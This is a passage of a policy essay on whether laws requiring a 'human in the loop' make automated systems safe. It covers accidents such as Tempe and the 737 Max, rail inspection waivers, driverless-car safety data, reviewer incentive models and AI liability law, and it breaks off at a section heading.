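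Two licensed pilots were flying each of the Boeing 737 Max planes that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, but they lacked the information they needed. Boeing at first blamed the pilots. Investigators then found a design flaw in an automated flight-control system, training materials that told pilots too little about it, and a cockpit that did not properly inform them of what the system was doing.

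Distrusting the machine can also be dangerous. Ten sailors died in a collision after confusion over the steering of the destroyer USS John McCain. Its captain had learned from repeated glitches not to rely on the new navigation system, and he often ran it in its backup manual mode, which switched off safeguards that might have prevented the collision. A law that guarantees a manual fallback would need to ensure that the fallback is safe.

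Crootof and colleagues advise legislators to decide what the person is there to do, consider the setting, and then regulate the person, the machine and the organisation together. Their models are American rail and nuclear rules, which expect designers to work around human weaknesses. The Federal Railroad Administration requires designers of automatic train control to allow for operators' limited memory and attention. Their systems must warn operators before they have to act, explain what the automation has just done and why, and keep operators actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time so that their attention doesn't drift. Nuclear regulators have 563 pages of guidelines on the displays, alarms and workstations in a control room.

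Their example of how not to do it was the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The provider had to build a system that people could oversee, while the organisation using it only had to follow the instructions. Nobody was responsible for how the system and its overseer worked together, or had to train the overseer or give them any authority. Article 26 of the Act as passed fixes part of this, but the Act still divides the duty between two companies, and some problems in a control room may fall under neither company's share.

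### The death in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system fails. Crootof and colleagues explain that this blame also protects the technology, and the people who designed, bought or installed it, from scrutiny. A death in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea well in some ways and less well in others.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. Uber employed a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and take over if necessary. She also had to monitor a screen of diagnostic messages and mark events for engineers to study later. Until a few months earlier, Uber had put two people in each car and divided these tasks between them.

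The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The company relied on the driver to cover these gaps, but Vasquez was looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme.

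The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising drivers ineffectively and having no adequate way to deal with complacency caused by automation. Uber's cameras recorded its drivers, but managers rarely checked the footage.

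In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was partly to blame and had the power to stop the car, so she is a less sympathetic example than the captain of the McCain. But the critics' point doesn't require an innocent operator. Anyone who watches a machine drive for hours is likely to stop paying attention, and Uber had made that more likely by leaving her alone with it. Her presence also gave the company a reason to think it could safely test software that had no provision for a common kind of pedestrian. Prosecutors later charged her, but none of the people who had made those decisions.

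### Official doubts in 2026

Parliaments and financial regulators have since raised similar doubts. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement in an automated decision. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026) writes that the committee wants the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to form a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee recommended, among other things, that high-risk systems need approval before use, which is close to Green's remedy. It did not conclude that Britain should regulate less.

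Executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested in May that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop (Alexander, 2026, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*). British banks already work under a rule of this type, which makes a named senior manager answerable for what happens in their area, however the bank produces the result. Such a rule would deal with the injustice of Tempe, because the person held accountable is closer to whoever chose the system. It does less to prevent an accident. Loftus points out in *Who is accountable when AI gets it wrong?* that it is unclear how such a manager can meaningfully carry out the duty when AI acts faster than any human overseer can follow.

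The Bank of England (2026) summarised three discussions it held with banks and insurers in late 2025, where participants said that AI agents challenge the idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the wider system can do. These firms would also save money if they needed fewer reviewers. By contrast, the European Banking Authority has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee the work they hand to AI, including routine back-office tasks, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026).

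In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the casual use of "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and leaves out the rest. They trace part of the problem to two meanings of "loop". Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means passing on information without expecting action, whereas an engineer's control loop sends instructions back to a machine and changes what it does. A company can use the phrase to mean only that a person is kept informed, and let the public believe that the person can change what the system does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues advise asking what effect the person has on the decisions, and whether anybody has evidence of it.

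### What a weak rule is still worth

Someone who supports a review requirement can accept most of this and still want to keep the rule, because a weak requirement can be improved later. The EU's legislators improved theirs between the draft and the final Act, and Uber put a second person back in its cars when it resumed testing after the crash. Repealing a weak rule does not cause a legislature to pass Green's scheme, and may leave no rule at all. Even in the Michigan unemployment cases, where human review left many false accusations standing, few of the people accused would have preferred no review.

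Whether a weak rule is better than none depends on what else the company does because of it. Suppose that a grid company's AI makes 10 harmful proposals a year, that thorough testing would cut this to 5, and that a mediocre reviewer catches 30% of whatever remains. These invented figures give the number of harmful actions that get through:

| Harmful actions a year | Without testing | With testing |
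|---|---|---|
| **No reviewer** | 10 | 5 |
| **Reviewer who catches 30%** | 7 | 3.5 |

Supporters compare outcomes within a column, and the reviewer helps in both. Critics fear a diagonal move, in which a company that would otherwise have tested the software skips testing because it has a reviewer, and harmful actions rise from 5 to 7. With these figures, a reviewer who replaces testing has to catch more than half of the errors to leave the public better off, while one who is added to testing only has to catch some, provided that the reviewer does not reject too many good proposals.

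Lawmakers could fix this fairly easily by requiring review and stating that it is not a reason to relax any requirement for testing or engineering protection. The EU has partly done the reverse, since some of the grid tools in the Commission's examples are not subject to the high-risk duties, largely because an operator checks their output.

Green doubts that improving human review would be enough. He agrees that better design can help, for instance by making people commit to a preliminary judgement before they see the algorithm's answer, and says it is an open question how much. But training reduces automation bias without removing it. He also argues that even a perfect reviewer would make some systems seem respectable that are unjust even when they work as intended, such as facial recognition that police use mainly against one group.

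### From courtrooms to control rooms

That last objection has little force in most control rooms, except against decisions about who loses power. People argue about whether a judge should consult a risk score at all, but hardly anyone thinks it unjust to use AI to relieve an overloaded power line. Crootof and colleagues likewise consider human dignity a minor issue where AI manages networks or saves energy.

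Training and licences are a weaker answer to Green than they first appear, because judges are highly trained too, and the research he cites finds that even experts defer to machines. The better feedback a grid operator gets may matter more. Instruments show within moments where the power went after an operator opens a breaker, whereas nobody finds out whether a person detained by a judge would have committed a crime if released. The operator can also run a separate simulation of the proposed switching before accepting it, and no equivalent exists for a prediction about a defendant. In the terms of Wilson and colleagues, the operator is in a real control loop, the kind that engineers first drew the diagram to describe.

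Such feedback teaches operators about ordinary errors but little about the rare proposal that looks normal and would start a blackout, the most important kind to catch. Operators also often can't delay a decision when they suspect a mistake, whereas a welfare officer can usually put the file aside until the next day. For these reasons, review in a control room may work worse than in the settings Green studied.

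The surrounding rules also differ. Crootof and colleagues chose rail and nuclear power as examples of good practice because regulators there already specify displays, training and procedures in detail. Those rules would support a review requirement added to them. A law covering every state agency or every utility would impose the same requirement without that support. A small water company, for example, has no simulator and perhaps one operator on a night shift.

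The argument about blame applies here almost unchanged, because it originated in industrial cases. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island accident, where an instrument indicated that an open valve was closed and no instrument showed whether water covered the core. Observers could easily blame the accident on operator error, and many did.

Green's demand for evidence probably suits control rooms better than the offices he had in mind. His experiments with volunteers would be of little use, since volunteers can't run a grid. But licensed operators already train on simulators, and a company could test them there with a mix of good and harmful proposals from the assistant before connecting it to anything. The staffing analysis that Part 53 requires for new reactors is similar. If a utility could not show that its operators rejected the harmful proposals, it would have to improve the screen,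 reduce the workload or leave the assistant switched off. It would learn this before an accident led anyone to look for someone to blame.

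## The case for regulating safety results instead of staffing

A simulator test might show that operators reject harmful proposals, but it might also show that the plant is just as safe without operators. Some companies and regulators would then let the operators go. They favour performance-based rules. For example, a grid regulator might limit how many customers a company may black out through faulty switching each year, and let the company meet the limit with operators, software or both.

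Supporters argue that people make mistakes too, so keeping them in control is not necessarily the safe choice. A law that gives a person a fixed task tends to outlast the technology that made the task necessary. Broad definitions of AI also cover control software that has worked well for decades. Where automation is safer, delaying it leads to avoidable deaths.

### What California's utilities objected to

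The complaint about definitions came up repeatedly in the fight over SB 1011. The bill's first version covered "automated decision systems". It required human approval for high-risk ones and barred them from carrying out actions by themselves. It also required utilities to run each system in a trial mode for 18 months, with people auditing every change, before using it in operations. The California Municipal Utilities Association, which represents publicly owned utilities, called this "a de-facto ban". It pointed out that the bill exempted spam filters and firewalls but not automatic reclosers or the software that manages the grid.

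The staff of the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications largely agreed. They read the high-risk category as also covering wildfire models and SCADA, the networks of sensors and controls that utilities use to monitor their equipment. The text did not specify whether systems already in operation were exempt, so utilities might have had to put their reclosers through the 18-month trial. The approval rule could also have made the grid more dangerous by keeping utilities from using devices that act immediately to prevent injuries and fires.

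The May version addressed much of this criticism. It dropped the trial period, let the state's utility regulator decide where human review belonged, and borrowed a definition of AI from existing California law, which requires a system to "infer" from its input how to generate outputs. According to the California Senate Rules Committee, the California Chamber of Commerce still objected that the definition probably covered outage management systems, power plant controls and the platforms that coordinate small energy sources. This objection is less convincing than the complaint about the first version. A recloser that follows a fixed rule arguably does not infer anything, although a program that works out the location of a fault from scattered reports may well meet the definition.

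Opponents also said the regulator was not equipped to regulate AI models. The Southern California Public Power Authority added that public utilities would have to write policies even if they used no AI, which it called a "paper exercise".

A better definition would resolve most of these objections, so they are mainly a case against a badly drafted rule. None of the opponents quoted in the two committees' analyses proposed a required safety level for utilities instead. But their doubt about the regulator's expertise gives some support to regulating results, because an agency that can't evaluate an AI model may still be able to count outages.

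### Automated track inspection

American railroads have proposed a measurable standard. Federal rules written in 1971 require inspectors to examine most busy main lines twice a week, on foot or from a slow vehicle. Railroads can now also use lasers and cameras mounted on a train to measure the track's geometry, including the distance between the rails and whether they are level, straight or twisted. In April 2025 their trade group, the Association of American Railroads, asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) to let its members cut visual inspections to two a month. In return, the railroads would measure the track by machine every month and keep geometry defects below a set rate.

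The main evidence came from tests that the FRA had allowed since 2018. On BNSF, one of the largest railroads, manual inspections found 0.01 defects per 100 miles over two years. On the section where BNSF combined machines with fewer visual inspections, they found 4.54 per 100 miles, according to *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press report in The Hill. Both figures appear to count only geometry defects. The Association of American Railroads' *AAR ATI Waiver Request Fact Sheet* (2025) mentions a test in which machines found 200 times more defects than people did. The association also says automated inspection has in some cases cut geometry defects by 90%, according to Leffler's *FRA Greenlights Expanded Rail Track Tech Tests*.

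Fewer routine inspections also free up inspectors. In the tests, inspectors occupied the track for about a quarter less time once visual inspections became weekly, according to *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety*, a comment supporting the railroads from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank. Inspectors could spend that time on switches, which the railroads agree people inspect better than machines do. Norfolk Southern said that in its own 18-month test, track conditions the machines can't detect improved for this reason.

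These tests provide much more evidence about adding machines to track inspection than about removing people from it. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) noted in its decision on the request that several of the railroads never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum during their tests. An advisory group met 11 times to review the results but could not agree on a recommendation. In October 2024 the FRA proposed requiring the machines in addition to human inspections, according to Transportation Today's *Revised track safety regulations proposed by FRA*. Fourteen months later, under a new presidential administration, the FRA let the machines replace some of those inspections.

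#### The union's reply

The track workers' union, BMWED, wants railroads to use the machines more often, but only as a supplement. It says they miss problems such as loose fasteners, rotten ties, washed-out ballast (the rock under the track) and obstructions, and can detect only 26% of all track defects. But elsewhere in the same statement, it describes the other 74% as a share of the defects that human inspectors identified, which is a weaker claim because it leaves out defects that only a machine found.

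The railroads answer that track geometry reveals the other problems, because the rails move out of line when ties or ballast fail. This is plausible for gradual decay but less so for a cracked rail or a tree on the line, which may not change the geometry before a train arrives.

BMWED also published counts from the data that two railroads filed before they reduced inspections:

| | Found by people, all kinds | Found by people, geometry only | Found by machines |
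|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 7,142 | 156 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 645 | 16 | 35 |

The union emphasises the gap between the first and last columns, but the machines look only for geometry defects. They found more than four times as many of those as people did on BNSF, and about twice as many on Union Pacific. However, BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 of the most serious geometry defects while its machines found only 10, which weakens the railroads' case too. People and machines evidently catch different things, which is a good argument for using both but doesn't settle how often people need to inspect the track.

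#### What the regulator decided

On 5 December 2025 the FRA granted part of the request, for five years. Railroads that join may cut visual inspections to one a week; the request had sought two a month. Machines must measure the track at least monthly, and a qualified person must review the data. The railroad must act on the most serious defects immediately and on the rest within 24 hours.

The results part of the rule allows machines to find no more than 2 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 serious enough to require a large cut in train speed. A railroad that exceeds either limit must go back to two visual inspections a week until its track improves. For instance, if machines test a 500-mile group of lines and find one serious defect, the rate is 0.2 per 100 miles and the whole group must go back to two visual inspections a week. But railroads choose their own groups,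 and BNSF divided about 24,000 miles of track into two. A group of 12,000 miles could have 12 serious defects and stay within the limit, even if they were all on the same stretch.

The ceilings have a larger gap, because they count only what the machines can measure. A railroad could still meet both ceilings if cracked ties and loose fasteners accumulated because inspectors came half as often. The FRA partly covers this gap by requiring monthly reports on the defects inspectors find, and notice within 24 hours of any derailment. It has also said it will look at the first year's results before considering further cuts.

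Union Pacific began in March 2026, followed by BNSF, CSX and Norfolk Southern. It is too early to tell whether derailments have changed. Trains derailed twice near Altoona, Pennsylvania, after Norfolk Southern's permission took effect there in August, but the railroad told the local paper that it had not reduced visual inspections in the region (Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026)). Those derailments are therefore not evidence against reducing inspections. As the FRA points out in its decision, a good record on track where inspections have not been reduced is not evidence for reducing them either.

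Congress may end the experiment. In May 2026 a House committee voted 35 to 31 to add human inspection requirements to its transport bill (Roll Call, *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee*, 2026). The amendment, proposed by Titus, a Nevada Democrat, would require visual inspections at least twice a week on faster main lines. *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Kea Wilson, 2026) reports that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to chair the committee next year, has said he won't start the bill from scratch. But Larsen voted against this amendment because he was honouring a deal between the committee's leaders.

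### Driverless cars and trucks

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has gone much further than the railroads. Its cars carry passengers with no driver on board, although remote staff can assist them. Because car crashes are common, researchers can compare its record with that of human drivers:

| What the study counted | Waymo miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
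| Crashes reported to police | 7.1 million | 55% lower |
| Crashes with a reported injury | 7.1 million | 80% lower |
| Insurance claims for property damage | 25.3 million | 88% lower |
| Insurance claims for injury | 25.3 million | 92% lower |

The insurance figures come from *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which summarises this research. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, in a comparison with only the newest human-driven cars, many of which have automatic safety features. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), another review of this work, reports that a later study of 56.7 million miles found the biggest improvement in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

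Waymo's researchers produced the crash studies, and the company worked with the insurer Swiss Re on the insurance claims. This is a reason for caution, though insurers have money at stake in getting claim rates right. The results also apply only to Waymo's software in the cities where it operates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every company that reports driverless crashes to the federal government, but it lacks data on their mileage, so it can compare only the types of crashes, not how often they happen.

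The choice of what to count can change the result of a safety comparison. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, against about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The difference is hard to interpret because the incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report to the police, and they come from several states while the miles come only from California. A regulator setting a safety level for driverless cars would first have to define which incidents and miles to count.

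The argument about delay is strongest here. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose that driverless vehicles would halve the death rate, but a rule requiring a person on board made them so expensive that it kept them from doing 5% of the driving for one year. The rule would lead to about 1,000 more deaths. If the vehicles would double the death rate, the rule would prevent about 2,000 deaths. The case for fast deployment therefore depends on knowing the death rate for driverless vehicles, and Waymo's comparisons mostly concern injuries and damage.

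Legislators have fought hardest over trucks. California's legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a trained human operator in self-driving vehicles weighing more than 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters, the truck drivers' union, backed both bills. Governor Newsom vetoed both, saying of the first that existing regulation was sufficient. Neither side had much safety data from driverless heavy trucks, and results from driverless taxis transfer poorly to loaded trucks, which take far longer to stop.

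Trucks also show how rules written around a person can obstruct automation. When a commercial truck breaks down in the United States, the driver must set out warning triangles or flares within 10 minutes, which a driverless truck can't do. Leffler writes that federal regulators gave the developer Aurora and others a limited waiver to use flashing beacons on the cab instead, and required data on how well they work. A rule requiring only that other drivers get adequate warning would have made the waiver unnecessary, but someone would have had to decide what counts as adequate.

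### Why an accident-free record proves so little

Safety can be measured by counting track defects or car crashes, but chemical plant explosions and regional blackouts are too rare for this. A chemical or power company that wants to replace its operators therefore can't easily show that it has met a required safety level.

Suppose every plant of a certain kind has the same yearly chance of a disaster, *p*, and the plants have operated for a combined *n* years without one. The probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to *e*^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. This probability falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3.0, so *p* is at most about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

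To show that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year, the plants therefore need a combined total of about 30,000 years of operation without a disaster, which would take a hundred plants 300 years. If one disaster occurs, the requirement rises to about 47,000 years. All the world's commercial nuclear reactors together have operated for only about 20,000 years, with several serious accidents.

Even a technology twice as safe as required would usually fail this test. With a true risk of one in 20,000, half the permitted level, it would have only about a 22% chance of running for 30,000 plant-years without an accident. The calculation also assumes that nothing important changes, but suppliers often update AI models. After a major update, it is hard to say how much of the old record still applies.

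Waymo's data on deaths have the same limit. Its cars had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025. Even if there had been no deaths in those miles, the rule of three would show only that the rate was below about 1.8 per 100 million miles, and the American average is about 1.2.

Staffing rules have the same problem. No accident statistics support the railroads' two-person crews, and a regulator could not use disaster records to show that human approval keeps a plant's risk below one in 10,000. When neither approach can be justified this way, the outcome depends heavily on who has to supply the proof. Supporters of performance-based rules need other evidence, and they propose three kinds.

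### Testing the parts, simulating the whole and counting near misses

Engineers can test the parts of a system separately and combine the results. Suppose a plant's AI issues a dangerous command about once a year, and two independent safeguards must both fail before the command causes a disaster. If each safeguard fails once in 100 attempts, the risk of disaster is 1 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10,000 a year. By the rule of three, about 300 tests without a failure show that a safeguard fails no more than 1% of the time. Six hundred tests of the two safeguards, plus a few years of counting dangerous commands, could then replace most of the 30,000 plant-years needed to measure the risk directly.

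This calculation holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. If both read the same sensor, a false reading could make both fail at once. If the second safeguard fails one time in ten when the first fails, the risk rises tenfold to one in 1,000, although each safeguard would still pass its own 300 tests. Nuclear regulators accept analysis of this general kind in Part 53, which lets reactors that stay safe without human action rely less on licensed operators. But those reactors are safe because of their physical design, which is easier to analyse than a learned model.

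Simulation can put the whole system through years of emergencies in a few days. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated traffic and on a closed track in Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver, and the tests exposed dangerous situations that nobody had known it handled badly. On these results, a regulator could have refused the system a licence without putting anyone on a public road at risk. The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and it would probably have failed a test of this kind.

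Simulation is much better at showing that a system is unsafe than that it is safe. Autoware failed so badly that modest errors in the simulator hardly matter. A pass shows only that a system can handle the situations testers thought to include, at the frequencies they assumed. A power grid simulation might omit the unusual combination of storm and repairs that supporters of human review worry about.

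A regulator can count near misses in the real world. Track defects are a kind of near miss, so the FRA could set a ceiling on them without waiting for derailments. A grid regulator could similarly count the times an AI proposed switching that would have overloaded a line, but a relay or an operator stopped it. If past records showed that one such event in 1,000 led to a major blackout, a fall in their number would be meaningful evidence of improved safety within a year or two. But new software may fail without producing such warnings, which would make a falling count falsely reassuring. Companies can also lower the count without improving safety. The FRA forbids railroads from lowering the speed limit just before a machine inspection so that fewer defects register, then raising it again without making repairs.

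This evidence would only exist if companies had to report it. The first version of SB 1011 would have required utilities to report within 24 hours if an automated system's output led to a switching error, a safety hazard or an outage for more than 500 customers. The May version did not include these reports in its list of required standards, and industry groups had already opposed incident reporting under SB 833. Companies that want the government to judge them by results have to disclose those results, including failures that hurt nobody.

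## The case for rewarding oversight through liability, insurance, rates and taxes

A company that reports every near miss still decides how much to spend on preventing the next one. Some economists and lawyers would leave that decision with the company but give it a financial reason to invest in oversight. The law could make it pay more for an accident, insurers could charge it less if its control-room staff are well trained, or a regulator could let it profit from training operators as it now profits from buying equipment. The company would then gain from making review work, whereas it could meet a review mandate by hiring someone who simply approves everything. But rewarding the company doesn't automatically change how its operators do their jobs.

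### What the reviewer gains from checking

Suppose an operator decides, for each proposal from the AI, whether to check it properly. A check costs the operator *c* in time and effort and catches an error, if there is one, with probability *d*. Missing an error costs the operator *L*, perhaps through a reprimand or a lost bonus. If a fraction *p* of the proposals are wrong, a check saves the operator *p* × *d* × *L* on average, so checking pays only if

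*p* > *c* / (*dL*).

With *c* = 2, *d* = 0.8 and *L* = 500, the threshold is 2/400, or 0.5%.

| AI's error rate | Average saving from a check | Cost of a check | Errors missed per 10,000 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.6% | 2.4 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.4% | 1.6 | 2 | 40 |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 2 | 10 |

A self-interested operator therefore checks a more accurate system less. When the error rate falls from 0.6% to 0.4%, the operator stops checking, and the number of errors that get through rises from 12 to 40. A large enough improvement still makes the public safer, since only 10 errors occur at a rate of 0.1%. But an error that costs the operator 500 may cost a city millions, so checking can remain worthwhile for everyone else long after it stops saving the operator money.

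Raising the penalty soon becomes impractical. To keep the operator checking, *L* would have to be 2,500 at an error rate of 0.1% and 25,000 at 0.01%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a worker's pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate formulas have the same problem, because any payment based only on accuracy has to grow without limit as errors become rarer. The paper proposes planting known errors among the real outputs (seeded tests) and paying a bonus for catching them, so that the reward for checking no longer depends on how often the AI fails.

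The business professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon had earlier found the same problem for simpler payments. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they conclude that a rational company might delay using a better AI, accept its occasional failures without review, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged.

Real operators also have consciences and professional pride, which make a missed error worse for them than the employer's penalty alone. But *d*, the operator's chance of catching an error, probably doesn't stay at 0.8. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. If *d* fell to 0.4, the threshold would double to 1%.

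Lowering *c*, the cost of a check, is often cheaper than raising *L*. If a company cut *c* from 2 to 0.5 by setting aside time for checks and providing a quick independent simulation, checking would be worthwhile at error rates down to 0.125%. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends removing output targets that discourage scrutiny and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from approval. A control room manager could adopt both measures without waiting for a law.

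### Who should have the final say

Decision authority is also an incentive. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a company that can let either an employee or an AI make the final decision. Both look for a good option. The AI has a fixed probability of finding one and recommends whatever suits the company best. The employee can raise the probability of finding one by working harder, but has slightly different preferences from the company's. Whichever has authority takes the other's suggestion only after finding nothing.

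An employee without authority works less, because the effort matters only when the AI fails. Giving the employee authority restores some of that effort, but the company then sometimes gets the employee's favourite option instead of its own. The table applies the model to invented figures. The company gets 90% as much value from the employee's favourite as from its own, the employee gets half as much value from the company's favourite as from their own, and the burden of effort on the employee rises with the square of the effort.

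| | Employee decides | AI decides |
|---|---|---|
| **AI finds a good option 60% of the time** | | |
| Chance that the employee finds one | 70% | 40% |
| Value to the company (maximum 1) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| **AI finds a good option 95% of the time** | | |
| Chance that the employee finds one | 53% | 5% |
| Value to the company (maximum 1) | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With the mediocre AI, the company does better if the employee decides, but it does better leaving the decision to the excellent AI, even though the employee then hardly tries.

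For infrastructure, the important cases are those in which neither the employee nor the AI finds anything. With the excellent AI, this happens about 2.4% of the time if the employee decides and 4.8% if the AI does. If finding nothing means a blackout, and outsiders bear most of the cost, letting the AI decide would suit the company but double the number of blackouts.

Athey and colleagues also find that a company may gain from deliberately using a worse AI so that its employees keep making an effort. That would be a bad idea for a power grid, where the extra errors would be real. Planting simulated errors could keep operators attentive without endangering anyone.

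### Which tools exist

Governments, insurers and unions already use some version of most of these incentives, but seldom to reward the supervision of AI.

| Tool | Already in use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Negligence law; EU product liability for software | Protection for companies that prove their oversight works |
| Insurance | AI exclusions; nuclear premiums linked to performance ratings | Lower premiums for tested oversight of AI |
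| Utility rates | Accounts reserved for particular work | A bonus for operators' performance in tests of AI errors |
| Taxes | Immediate deductions for equipment and software | An automation tax; a credit for training overseers |
| Procurement | Federal conditions on agencies' high-impact AI | Contracts that require a minimum catch rate |
| Union contracts | Limits on automation at US ports | Guaranteed time to review AI proposals |

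### Making companies pay for accidents

The company in the earlier example, whose operators cost $4 million a year, would keep them if it had to pay for more than $400 million of the damage from an accident. Liability law can increase the share it pays without any rule about operators.

American courts usually ask whether a company was negligent. Under one common test, the Hand formula, a company was negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The test counts harm to everybody, so a company that cut those operators would fail it. But victims also have to prove that an operator would probably have caught the mistake. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* adds that the formula gives no clear answer when a person could not realistically have checked the output, for instance when an AI detects a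 pattern in a medical scan that no doctor can see. Htin would have courts ask instead whether the company designed the reviewer's job around human abilities and trained its staff for the AI's failures, and would require developers to show that people can oversee their systems.

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a victim must show that a product was defective and caused the harm, but need not prove carelessness. The directive counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Courts must presume a defect if the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the AI Act's infrastructure rules apply, a supplier might face this presumption if operators could not effectively override its software.

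Under Article 13, a supplier owes the victim full compensation when a defect and somebody else's mistake together cause the damage. The supplier of a defective switching assistant would therefore owe a victim the full amount even if an operator had clicked "approve", although national law might let the supplier recover some of the money from the grid company.

The directive covers only part of the damage from an infrastructure accident. Individuals can claim for death, injury, lost personal data, and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work, but a factory could not claim for a week's lost production. The directive also puts most of the pressure on the supplier, although the grid company decides how many operators are on shift. Older products stay under the previous law unless they are substantially updated, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*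 (2026). National parliaments also have to put the directive into law. Less than four months before the deadline, three of the 27 member states had done so and five had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have put more pressure on the grid company. Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, if a deployer ignored its instructions for monitoring a high-risk system, a court could have presumed that this fault led to the AI's harmful output. Suppliers would have faced a similar presumption if they had not designed the system for effective human oversight. The presumption suited cases in which a company let an AI run unwatched. It would have done little about careless review, because an operator who approves a bad proposal has no influence on what the AI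 proposed. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", as Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports, and formally withdrew it that October.

#### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some liability if it has taken specified precautions. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes a Texas law that gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence would not stop victims of a plant explosion from suing for negligence. Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would go further and protect companies from product liability suits. To qualify, developers would have to test and audit their systems and send the results to the attorney general, but deployers would need only a risk management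 framework that incorporates outside standards.

This is too generous for deployers, because a company could get the protection just by writing a document. A safe harbour would reward oversight more directly if the company had to show that its operators catch errors. It could also reduce only punitive damages and leave victims' compensation intact. None of the bills that Fryc describes works this way.

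By contrast, California's AB 316 bars a company from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* suggests that companies may now need records of human oversight to show that they took reasonable care. The law thus gives them a reason to employ reviewers, but also a reason to collect signatures for use in court, whether or not the reviews were thorough.

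#### Blaming the reviewer

Some proposals would protect the developer and leave the professional who used the AI responsible for its mistakes. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would give developers conditional immunity for errors when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to disclose how they built and tested the product (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*). A similar rule for control rooms would make the operator a moral crumple zone by law and give the supplier less reason to make errors easy to spot. Other members of Congress want more liability for developers. In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

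Legal scholar Marnie Silva Urdaneta argues that courts should look for whoever controlled the conditions that mattered, even if someone else signed. Silva Urdaneta's requirements for real control, listed in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), resemble the protections for reviewers in the April version of SB 1011. The victim would still have to show that deficient oversight caused the harm, so the company would not be liable automatically.

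#### The limits of liability

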